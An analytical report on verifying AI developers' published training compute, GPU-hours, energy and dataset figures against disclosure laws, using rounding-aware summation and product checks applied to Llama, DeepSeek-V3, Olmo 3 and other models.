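California's main law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a good deal of text but very few numbers. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. It therefore partly settles which operations belong in the total, but it does not require developers to publish that total.

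Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report giving the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. These summaries may include test scores, but they don't have to. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator might later be able to test figures the public never saw.

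SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety framework. An invented score on a test of bioweapons knowledge would probably break these rules, but an inflated mathematics score or a wrong token count probably would not. The law exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect most honest arithmetic mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

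Another Californian law, AB 2013, does require developers of generative AI to publish the number of data points in their training datasets, as part of a summary that also includes the datasets' sources or owners. Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence* lists the law as in force since 1 January 2026. But the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lets developers give the number in general ranges, and use estimates for datasets that keep changing. A developer could list an exact size for every dataset and a total, which would allow a summation test, but it does not have to. Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, points out that the law has no compliance mechanism and does not define how detailed a "high-level" summary should be.

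New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) uses the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, and nearly the same list of contents for a developer's report. It has no field for compute, dataset size or test scores.

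New York's ban on false statements also follows California's, including the good-faith exemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The ban covers every developer of a frontier model, but these penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details, and they can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they don't correct false information in it.

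New York's law could become more useful for checking figures without new legislation. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. For example, the office could require developers to report their compute by training stage if it decided this would serve safety and transparency.

The Hiroshima Process is a set of principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD's reporting framework for it is voluntary and imposes no fines. Companies mainly answer open-ended questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. These can be informative, but they seldom contain totals that readers could check by adding up the parts. Securities filings carry stricter liability for false statements, but they mostly report money rather than FLOP or tokens.

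### Which disclosures a reader can test

The table shows what each channel offered in December 2026, with New York's law included because it was about to take effect.

| Source | Figures | Breakdown | Reader | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and technical reports | Test scores; sometimes GPU-hours, parameters or tokens | Sometimes, by model size, training stage or subject | Anyone | Summation, product or granularity check, depending on the document |
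| Company reports for the Transparency Index | Compute and data size, if the company discloses them | Sometimes, by language or domain | Anyone | Summation test for a few companies, such as IBM |
| EU public summary | Data size in broad ranges | By type of content, with no sizes by source | Anyone | None that is precise |
| *Model Documentation Form* | Parameters, data points, time, compute and energy | Data by use; hardware days by chip | AI Office on request; national authorities through it | Product checks |
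| SB 53 report | None required | None required | Anyone | Granularity check, if the developer includes scores |
| AB 2013 summary | Number of data points, possibly in ranges | Optional | Anyone | Summation test, if the developer gives exact sizes |
| RAISE Act report, from 2027 | None required | None required | Anyone | Granularity check, if the developer includes scores |
| OECD Hiroshima report | Few, mostly in prose | None required | Anyone | Rarely any |

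## Deciding how large a gap counts as a failure

Correct figures often don't add up exactly after rounding. XBRL is a digital format for company accounts, and XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* gives the example of a company with €12,141,123 owed to it and €45,441,321 in cash. These add up to €57,582,444 in current assets. To the nearest €0.1 million, the parts are 12.1 and 45.4, which add up to 57.5, but the total rounds to 57.6.

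A tester who allowed no gap would raise many false alarms. In *Algorithms for Correcting Sign Errors and Rounding Errors in Business Survey Data*, Scholtus worked with 4,725 questionnaires from Dutch wholesalers, in which 26,791 sums failed. Correcting the gaps of one or two units, which are probably due to rounding, cut the failures to 15,470.

### The largest gap that rounding can explain

Rounding a figure to the nearest unit *u* moves it by at most *u*/2. If a developer rounds its total to unit u₀ and its parts to units u₁ to uₙ, the gap will be largest when the total moves one way and all the parts move the other way:

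largest gap from rounding = (u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ) / 2

Suppose a developer reports three stages of training that took 7.4, 3.3 and 0.9 million GPU-hours. They add up to 11.6 million. The result of the test depends on how the developer wrote the total:

| Total as written | Rounding unit | Gap | Largest gap from rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.4 | (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65 | Pass |
| 12.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2 | Fail |

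The true sum of the parts lies between 11.45 and 11.75. Rounding can explain a reported total of "12", which covers 11.5 to 12.5 and so overlaps that range, but not "12.0", which covers only 11.95 to 12.05. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) uses the same method for company accounts, turning each figure into a range and adding the ranges.

In XBRL, each figure has a label giving its precision, so software can distinguish an exact 5,000 from one rounded to the nearest thousand. AI developers' reports have no such label, so "12" may be rounded to the nearest whole number or may be 12.0 with the zero left off. If the test result depends on the rounding unit, the tester should ask the developer for another digit before concluding that the report fails.

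Some people also truncate figures, which means cutting off the extra digits. "12" then means at least 12 but less than 13, while the parts add up to at least 11.6 but less than 11.9, so the report that passed under ordinary rounding now fails. XBRL's software has a separate setting for truncation and assumes that a company uses one method throughout its report, but real documents can mix the two. In the worked examples in its guidelines on training compute, the European Commission truncates 1.663 × 10²³ FLOP to 1.6 × 10²³ but rounds 3.672 × 10²³ to 3.7 × 10²³. Doubling the limit covers any mixture of the two methods.

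### Long breakdowns and percentages

The limit becomes too generous when a breakdown has many parts, because some will have been rounded up and others down, and the errors partly cancel. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the gap that remains. JCGM (2008), an international guide to uncertainty in measurement, gives the variance of a single figure shown to the nearest *u* as u²/12, assuming that every true value within the range is equally likely. Variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the gap is:

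standard deviation = √((u₀² + u₁² + … + uₙ²) / 12)

If a total and its 20 parts are each rounded to the nearest 0.1 million GPU-hours, rounding can produce a gap of up to 1.05 million, but the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.13 million. A gap of 0.9 million is within that limit but nearly seven standard deviations from zero, so rounding is a very unlikely explanation. A reasonable tolerance is three standard deviations or the limit, whichever is smaller, which here is 0.4 million.

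XBRL US uses a simpler rule to check whether quarterly figures match those for longer periods. It bases the tolerance on the least precise figure, then doubles it. This is good enough for a few quarters, but the tolerance does not grow with the number of parts, so it would be too strict for a long list of data sources.

Percentages have an exact total of 100, so u₀ is zero. Diaconis and Freedman (1979), in *On Rounding Percentages*, analysed an earlier finding that rounded percentages add up to exactly 100 about three-quarters of the time with three categories and two-thirds with four. Their formula for large numbers of categories gives a probability of about 44% for ten. A dataset breakdown that adds up to 99% or 101% therefore shouldn't count as a failure.

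Athanasopoulos notes that if many tables add up to exactly 100%, a reader begins to suspect that the reporter forced them to. The reporter may only have adjusted the largest category in each table to make it look tidy, but the test then can't show whether the original figures added up.

### Extending the method to product checks

For a product check, the tester multiplies the lowest possible inputs together, then the highest, and sees whether the resulting range overlaps the range for the reported figure. This is called interval arithmetic. The European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens works as follows:

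- lowest compute = 6 × 3.75 billion × 3.25 trillion = 7.31 × 10²² FLOP
- highest compute = 6 × 3.85 billion × 3.35 trillion = 7.74 × 10²² FLOP

The reported 7.5 × 10²² FLOP passes, as would any figure from 7.3 to 7.7 × 10²². The inputs are each rounded to two significant figures, which leaves a combined margin of about 3% either way.

The margin is wider for numbers beginning with 1. A model reported to have 11 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens could have used from 6.6 to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% either way.

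The method can also excuse a small mistake. The Commission gives 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, but the product rounds to 1.7 × 10²³. If 18 trillion is itself rounded, however, the true product could be as low as 1.61 × 10²³, so the reported figure passes.

Rounding is often the smallest source of uncertainty in a product check. The factor of 6 is an approximation, and the hardware formula needs a figure for utilisation, which the tester may have to guess. The Commission assumes 50% for a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30%, the result would be 4.0 × 10²³. A tester who has to guess the utilisation should use a range for it too, though the check will then detect only large errors.

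### Rounding, a fixed percentage or the Commission's 30%

A tester could instead allow a fixed percentage, as CDP does with its 5 points. The European Commission has a much wider allowance for training compute. Developers may use any method of estimation if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Applied to four sets of GPU-hour figures, in millions, the three rules give quite different results:

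| Total | Sum of parts | Gap as share of total | Rounding only | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.6 | 3.3% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12.0 | 11.6 | 3.3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 10, to the nearest million | 8.7 | 13% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 3 (three parts of 1) | 25% | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The last report could be accurate, since three stages of 1.3 million hours each round to 1 million, while their total of 3.9 million rounds to 4 million. A fixed percentage tolerance therefore penalises developers for rounding. It can also allow large omissions from big projects. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 5% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

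The Commission designed its 30% margin for the difference between an estimate and the true value, whereas a summation test measures the gap between two of the developer's own figures. If a developer calculates its total by adding up its compute estimates for each stage, the total should match them apart from rounding, even if all the estimates are wrong.

The allowance is even looser if the developer estimates the total and the parts separately. Suppose it reports a total of 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stages that add up to 5.4 × 10²⁴. A true figure of 7 × 10²⁴ would be within 30% of each reported figure, even though the stages account for only 54% of the reported total. A summation test should therefore allow only for rounding, unless the developer explains that it estimated the total and the parts in different ways.

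### What the 30% allowance hides near the legal threshold

Suppose a developer reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With a margin of 30% of the reported figure (2.85 × 10²⁴), the true figure could be anywhere from 6.65 × 10²⁴ to 1.235 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model really took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the report would be within the margin even though the model was 20% over the threshold.

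The same doubt applies to any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the range around it includes the threshold. Two significant figures make 9.5 × 10²⁴ look accurate to within 1%, but the developer's uncertainty may be far larger than the rounding.

The Commission has a good reason to allow a 30% margin, since developers may have to estimate their compute before training is finished, when they do not yet know how long the chips will run or how well they will perform. That reason is weaker once training is over and the developer has its logs.

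The wording also lets developers choose between estimates. A developer might get 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ from another, and believe that both are within 30% of the true figure. On a literal reading, it could report the lower one. It must still document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty, so the AI Office could ask why it chose that method. The guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act requires.

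A summation test does not help here, because stages that are all too low by the same proportion still add up. For a figure this close to the threshold, the tester should report the whole range and say that the published number does not show which side of the threshold the model is on.

### Running many tests on one report

A long report may contain dozens of totals, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If correct figures fail a test 5% of the time, which corresponds to a tolerance of about two standard deviations, 20 independent tests on a flawless report have a 64% chance of producing at least one failure:

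1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance at 5% across 20 tests, each test can have a false alarm rate of only 0.25%, so the tolerance has to rise to about three standard deviations. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, as can happen when several breakdowns share a total and one wrong total makes them all fail. However, a wider tolerance also makes real errors easier to miss.

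A tester who uses the largest possible gap from rounding as the tolerance does not need the correction, since rounding can never exceed it.

In a survey of many reports, comparing the number of failures with the number expected by chance can be more useful. With 500 tests and a 5% false alarm rate, about 25 breakdowns would fail even if all were correct. If 120 failed, most of those failures would need another explanation, though the count would not show which ones.

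None of this helps if the tester has misread the rounding unit, because every test will repeat the mistake, as may have happened with Shell's emissions. XBRL International warns in its advice on adopting the newer checks that they can still raise false alarms when some of the parts are missing. It says organisations collecting accounts should encourage companies to review every mismatch but should not refuse reports that contain one.

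### Sorting gaps by cause

A gap larger than the tolerance needs an explanation, and its size and direction often suggest one. A tester can narrow down the causes in five steps:

1. Check that the total and the parts describe the same model, in the same unit and from the same version of the document.
2. Read the notes to see whether the total and the parts have the same boundary.
3. Compare the gap with each part and with other figures in the report.
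4. For each figure in turn, work out what value would close the gap, and see whether a simple slip could have turned that value into the published one.
5. Test any other breakdowns of the same total. If they all miss by the same amount, the total is probably wrong. If only one fails, the problem is probably in that breakdown.

The tester can then ask the developer a specific question:

| Cause | Signature | Question for the developer |
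|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Changing, adding or removing one digit, or swapping two neighbouring digits, closes the gap | Does this figure match your own records? |
| Unit error | One figure is too large or small by a factor such as 1,000, or by 24 if someone confused chip-days with GPU-hours | What unit is this figure in? |
| Missing category | The gap is positive, and other breakdowns of the same total add up | What does the total include that is not in any of the parts? |
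| Double counting | The gap is negative and equal to one of the parts or to an overlap between them | Does any part include work that is also listed elsewhere? |
| Different boundaries | The gap can run either way, and the notes define the total and the parts differently | Do both count experiments, failed runs and synthetic data? |
| Different dates | The gap disappears when both figures come from the same version | What date does each figure run to? |

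Typing errors are the easiest to recognise from the size of the gap. *Automatic correction of simple typing errors in numerical data with balance edits* (Scholtus, 2009) gives the example of a company that reports turnover of 353, costs of 283 and profit of 115. Turnover minus costs should equal profit, but it is 70. Changing the costs to 238 would fix this, and 283 is 238 with the last two digits swapped. If the error were in the turnover or the profit instead, it would have taken more than one slip. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a whole number by a multiple of 9, in this case 45. Replacing one digit changes it by a single digit followed by zeros, as in Imperial Oil's gap of 40 million tonnes.

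Scholtus applied this method to 4,381 questionnaires from Dutch wholesalers for 2007. Of the 2,026 sums that failed, 1,758 had gaps too large to treat as rounding. The method found 152 typing errors, of which 112 were a single wrong digit. Correcting all 152 fixed 195 of the failed sums, or about a tenth. Companies had filled in 570 of the questionnaires on paper, and these contained 96 of the typing errors, so such errors may explain an even smaller share of failures in AI developers' reports if the figures come straight from computer logs.

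The method works poorly on short numbers, because a single slip can explain almost any gap. In the report with a total of "12.0", changing 3.3 to 3.7 would close the gap, but so would changing 7.4 to 7.8. Scholtus ignored corrections involving numbers below 10 for a similar reason. When several corrections work equally well, the tester should ask about all the figures involved.

A unit error in one figure is usually obvious, since a part that is 1,000 times too large will far exceed the total. But if the developer makes the same error in every figure, the report will still add up. Statistics Netherlands looks for such errors by comparing a company's turnover with tax records or, if there are none, by comparing its turnover per employee with the previous year's median. A product check can reveal the same kind of error in an AI developer's report. If all the token counts are 1,000 times too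 high, they will add up but imply far more compute than the developer reports.

Missing categories, different boundaries and different dates are harder to tell apart, because each can produce a positive gap of any size. In the opening example, no single typing error in any of the stages would close the gap of 1.3 million GPU-hours. Crashed runs, experiments counted only in the total, or a total updated after another month of training could each explain it. XBRL US tells companies with a similar mismatch to check for missing items and incorrectly defined breakdowns. An outsider can make these checks only if the developer has published its definitions and dates, and otherwise has to ask for them.

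## Testing reported training compute

Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025. Its model card for them, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), gives a breakdown and a total for both GPU-hours and carbon emissions:

| | Scout | Maverick | Sum | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (millions) | 5.0 | 2.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Emissions (tons of CO2 equivalent) | 1,354 | 645 | 1,999 | 1,999 |

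Both gaps are zero. Rounding alone could have produced a gap of up to 0.06 million GPU-hours, because Scout's figure has only one decimal place. Either training Scout took almost exactly 5.00 million GPU-hours, or someone at Meta calculated the total from the rounded figures.

Meta's September 2024 model card for Llama 3.2 also passes, but its two totals cover different things. The copy in NousResearch's *Llama-3.2-1B* lists 370,000 GPU-hours for a model with about 1 billion parameters, 460,000 for one with about 3 billion, and 86,000 for generating logits. These add up to the reported total of 916,000. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token. Meta trained the two small models partly to match the logits of larger Llama 3.1 models.

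The emissions are 107 tons for the smaller model and 133 for the larger, which add up to the reported 240 tons. There is no emissions figure for the logits, which would have added about 25 tons at the same emissions per GPU-hour. Dividing 240 tons by 916,000 hours, which include the logits, therefore gives a rate about 9% too low. A summation test can't detect this, because each total matches its own parts.

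### What the Commission counts

The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For its indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it counts cumulative compute, including compute used for other work that made the model more capable.

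The guidelines list examples of what belongs in the cumulative figure:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or later | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights (parameter values) that the developer starts from or merges into the model | Training a teacher model for distillation |
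| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Llama 3.2 shows how awkward these rules can be to apply. The 86,000 hours spent producing logits probably count, since the logits were private training material, but training the teachers does not. However, Meta also made the small models by pruning, which means removing parameters from a trained model. If it pruned one of the teachers, that teacher's training would count too, because the small model started from its weights. Adding this inherited compute could raise the cumulative figure well above any figure in the card's table.

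### Using both formulas on Llama 4

In symbols, the Commission's two formulas for training compute are:

C = N · L · H · U

C ≈ 6 · P · D

The hardware formula for training compute multiplies the number of chips (N), seconds of use (L), peak speed (H) and utilisation (U). The other formula uses parameters (P) and training tokens (D). If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the hardware formula to each period and adds up the results.

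The multiplier is about 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the training emissions of large numbers of models, puts the usual multiplier between 5 and 8.

Developers who publish parameters, tokens, GPU-hours and the type of chip have supplied everything in both formulas except utilisation. A reader can set the formulas equal and work out how fast each chip must have run:

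speed per chip = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (GPU-hours × 3,600)

Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, and the model uses 17 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 4.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 5.0 million GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, gives 227 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per chip, which is 23% of the H100's peak of 989.

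This speed is plausible. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. It reports speeds between 195 and 325 TFLOP/s per chip in the main training stages of the larger model, on chips with the same nominal peak.

Scout actually has 109 billion parameters in total. It is a mixture-of-experts model, containing many sub-networks ("experts") but sending each token through only a few of them. The experts that a token skips do no arithmetic for it, so the formula needs the active parameters. Using all of them gives impossible results:

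| Model | Parameters in the formula | Compute (FLOP) | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion active | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 227 | 23% |
| Scout | 109 billion total | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,453 | 147% |
| Maverick | 17 billion active | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 262 | 26% |
| Maverick | 400 billion total | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,162 | 623% |

H100s can run twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, but even then Maverick would have needed three times the peak speed. Mistakenly counting total instead of active parameters would also put both models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it restricts the formula to dense models, in which the two counts are the same.

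The product check can show that figures are impossible, but it is much weaker at showing that they are accurate. If Scout had really taken 8 million GPU-hours, its chips would have averaged 142 TFLOP/s, which is slow but believable. Meta could then have reported 5.0 million and still passed the check. A developer could also cut its tokens and GPU-hours by the same proportion without changing the implied speed.

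### A tenfold conflict over one small model

The Commission's guidelines estimate the compute of eight unnamed models. One of them, "Model H", is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on 80 GB H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model's size, GPU-hours and chips all match those of Llama 3.2 1B.

Meta's card lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens for that model. With those numbers, the formula based on parameters and tokens gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure. If the hours and the token count are both right, the chips averaged about 50 TFLOP/s, or 5% of their peak.

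The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model, and they can't both be within the Commission's 30% margin of the true value. The Commission also used the eight models to help choose that threshold. Model H has the most compute of the eight by one method and the least by the other. The other seven range from 7.5 × 10²² to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10²³ would still have been a reasonable choice.

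A mistake in the token count is unlikely. The card gives it as "9T" in a table and 9 trillion in the text, and closing the gap would take almost 90 trillion. The card also says "up to", so the true figure could be lower, which would widen the gap. However, the count covers only pre-training, while the GPU-hours may also cover later stages, when Meta had the model generate answers and trained it on selected ones. This uses GPU time without adding to the token count.

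By the same formula, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 2.6 times as much compute as the smaller one, but it took only 1.24 times as many GPU-hours. Dividing the additional compute by the additional 90,000 GPU-hours gives about 330 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is a normal speed. Both models therefore appear to have used an ordinary number of GPU-hours for training, plus about 314,000 that did not depend on their size. Two models are too few to establish this pattern, but it would make sense if something other than the model was taking the time.

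Distillation could have caused this in two ways. The chips may have been idle much of the time while the teachers' logits loaded from storage, since these include a score for each of more than 100,000 possible tokens. If so, utilisation was very low and the true compute was close to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Alternatively, the teachers may have been running on the same chips during training. In that case the chips were busy, and the Commission's figure could be closer to the true compute.

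The 86,000 hours for generating logits were too few for both teachers to score all the data. The teachers have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token. Scoring 9 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak. The teachers may have scored only part of the data, or some of the scoring may have happened during the other 830,000 hours.

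Low utilisation seems the more likely explanation, because Meta listed logit generation separately and would presumably have counted all the hours spent running the teacher models there. Meta could settle the question by publishing the average utilisation and saying whether the training hours included running the teachers.

### Figures calculated from one another

When a card gives both GPU-hours and emissions, the emissions figure may not be independent evidence about the training run. Dividing emissions by GPU-hours gives 0.271 kilograms per GPU-hour for both Llama 4 models and 0.289 for both Llama 3.2 models. Meta explains that it used each chip's peak power of 700 watts, adjusted for the data centre's other power use. It seems to have multiplied the hours by a fixed rate for each card, so halving the hours would have halved the emissions too.

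Figures calculated from one another agree automatically, so their agreement adds no independent evidence about compute. Comparing them can still reveal an error made after the calculation, or recover a digit lost to rounding. If Scout had the same emissions rate as Maverick, it took between 4.98 and 5.01 million GPU-hours. This suggests that the unrounded figure behind the "5.0" in Meta's table was within about 0.02 million of 5 million.

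Measured energy is more informative, because anyone inventing the GPU-hours would also have to invent a believable pattern of power use. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report the resources used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They measured each chip's power draw more than once a second. It averaged 620 to 649 watts in pre-training and 272 to 361 watts in a later stage that trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers.

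The GPU-hours for the final training runs add up exactly to the reported total of 1,485,329. The 24 energy entries add up to 1,947,330 kilowatt-hours, three more than the total of 1,947,327 in the same table. Rounding each figure to the nearest kilowatt-hour gives a tolerance of about four, so the total passes.

Some of the energy figures, however, are not measurements. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others train the model on them. Dividing energy by GPU-hours, and by the factor of 2.088 that Morrison and colleagues use to account for the rest of the data centre, gives 600 watts per chip for each of the four generating runs, but between 129 and 218 watts for the training chips. Morrison and colleagues describe the 600 watts as an estimate, so they probably calculated the energy for generating answers from the hours. This affects one of their main findings, that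 generation used 87% of the energy spent on the last stages of training the larger reasoning model.

The paper's carbon figures are its energy figures multiplied by 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so they add no further evidence on compute, whether or not the energy was measured.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 became famous because it was so low. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks it down by stage, using Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market:

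| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Both columns add up exactly. The second had to, because DeepSeek multiplied every entry in the first by an assumed rental price of $2.

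DeepSeek probably calculated its pre-training total by multiplying two rounded figures. It states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the product is exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours it reports. If 180,000 is a measured rate rounded to the nearest thousand, the true total could be anywhere from about 2,657,000 to 2,671,000, even before allowing for rounding in the token count. A total taken from a log would match the product to the nearest thousand only about one time in 15. If DeepSeek did multiply the rounded figures, the four digits of the total suggest more precision than it had, but the effect on the cost would be negligible.

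The timing is also consistent. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would take 3.7 days to supply 180,000 GPU-hours and 54 days to complete all of the pre-training, which matches its statement that pre-training took less than two months.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Pre-training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies 343 TFLOP/s per chip. H800s have the same peak speed as H100s for this kind of arithmetic, so the chips ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit, so the lower percentage is arguably fairer. The choice doesn't affect the compute figure, because the Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision.

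*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result from V3's architecture, estimating 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This makes a large understatement of the hours less likely, but the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own description of the design, not on an outside record. The paper puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half the reported figure, mostly because it assumes a much lower price per GPU-hour.

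The sum is correct but narrow in scope. DeepSeek discloses that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Casper and colleagues' objection about R1, the model that V3 partly learned from, also concerns what the total should include. Under the Commission's rules, DeepSeek could leave out the compute that trained R1, but it would have to count the compute R1 used to generate private training data. The cost table has no separate entry for generating that data.

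A compute figure that covers only the final training run can leave out most of the total. Morrison and colleagues found that development of Olmo 3, including failed runs and experiments, took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. If DeepSeek had used the same share of its GPU-hours for development, V3 would have cost about $31 million in total at $2 per GPU-hour. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have needed far fewer experiments or reused earlier ones.

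The 82% leaves out another 4.9 million GPU-hours spent generating data on older AMD chips. A table in the paper adds these to the other hours, for a total of about 13.2 million. The sum is correct, but it combines hours on chips of very different speeds, as Morrison and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't be converted into FLOP using a single peak speed.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, gives the time each stage took instead of a single dollar figure. Post-training, for example, lasted about nine days, partly because the developers ran each stage several times with different settings. Readers learn more about the work involved this way, but they can't convert days to GPU-hours without knowing how many chips were running.

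### Reports from 2026

EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model from Engineering Group, an Italian technology company. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, give the GPU-hours, duration and number of chips for each stage of training, so readers can also check whether the chips could have supplied the hours:

| Stage | Reported GPU-hours | Duration and chips | Most hours possible |
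|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 23 days on up to 512 | 282,624 |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 20 hours on up to 512 | 10,240 |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 7 days on 64 | 10,752 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 10 days on 16 to 64 | 15,360 |

The stages add up to 253,000 GPU-hours, and the reported total is "approximately 250,000". The total passes the test if it was rounded to the nearest 10,000, as the wording suggests, but would fail if it was rounded to the nearest thousand.

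The mid-training entry exceeds what 64 chips could supply in seven days. Rounding can only just explain this, since seven and a half days would allow 11,520 hours and any figure from 11,500 rounds to 12,000. The long-context training entry is low instead. Its 2,000 hours imply an average of only 100 chips, so the developers either used all 512 very briefly or made a mistake in one of the figures. Replacing 2,000 with 10,240, the hours 512 chips would supply if used throughout, would raise the sum to about 261,000, further from the reported total, so the summation test slightly favours the lower figure.

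Ciarfaglia and colleagues also give compute for each stage, and the stages add up to the reported total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP for 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. The reported total implies a multiplier of 7.6 instead of 6, which is high but within the range in *Hugging Carbon*.

These two estimates may be less independent than they look. The developers multiplied GPU-hours by peak speed and by model FLOPs utilisation, which developers normally calculate from the number of operations a model's design requires per token and the number of tokens processed per second. Using that measure in the hardware formula largely turns the result back into an estimate from the model's design. A disagreement can still expose a mistake in the tokens or hours, but agreement is weak evidence that the count of operations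 per token was right.

Some developers publish parts without a total, so there is nothing to compare the sum with. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists seven figures for a model specialising in Indian languages, and they add up to about 53,200 GPU-hours. The figures also differ in what they cover. The one for long-context training covers all the cluster time allocated to it, including startup and recovery from failures, while the one for reinforcement learning covers only the run behind the released model. The report states these differences and lists what it excludes, including discarded runs and retries, so readers can tell what the sum covers.

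For Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, Xu and colleagues report a total of roughly 2 million GPU-hours. They attribute about 225,000 to the main stages of training a model with 8 billion parameters, 1.50 million to the same stages for a model with 70 billion, and "the remainder" to training both models on longer texts. Because the last part is defined as the remainder, the parts will always add up to the total.

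The report also gives the time and number of nodes (groups of four chips) for every phase. The long-text phases come to about 318,000 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 2.05 million, so the report also passes a real test. The reported energy of 1.1 gigawatt-hours is the total multiplied by an assumed 560 watts per chip, so it adds no further evidence.

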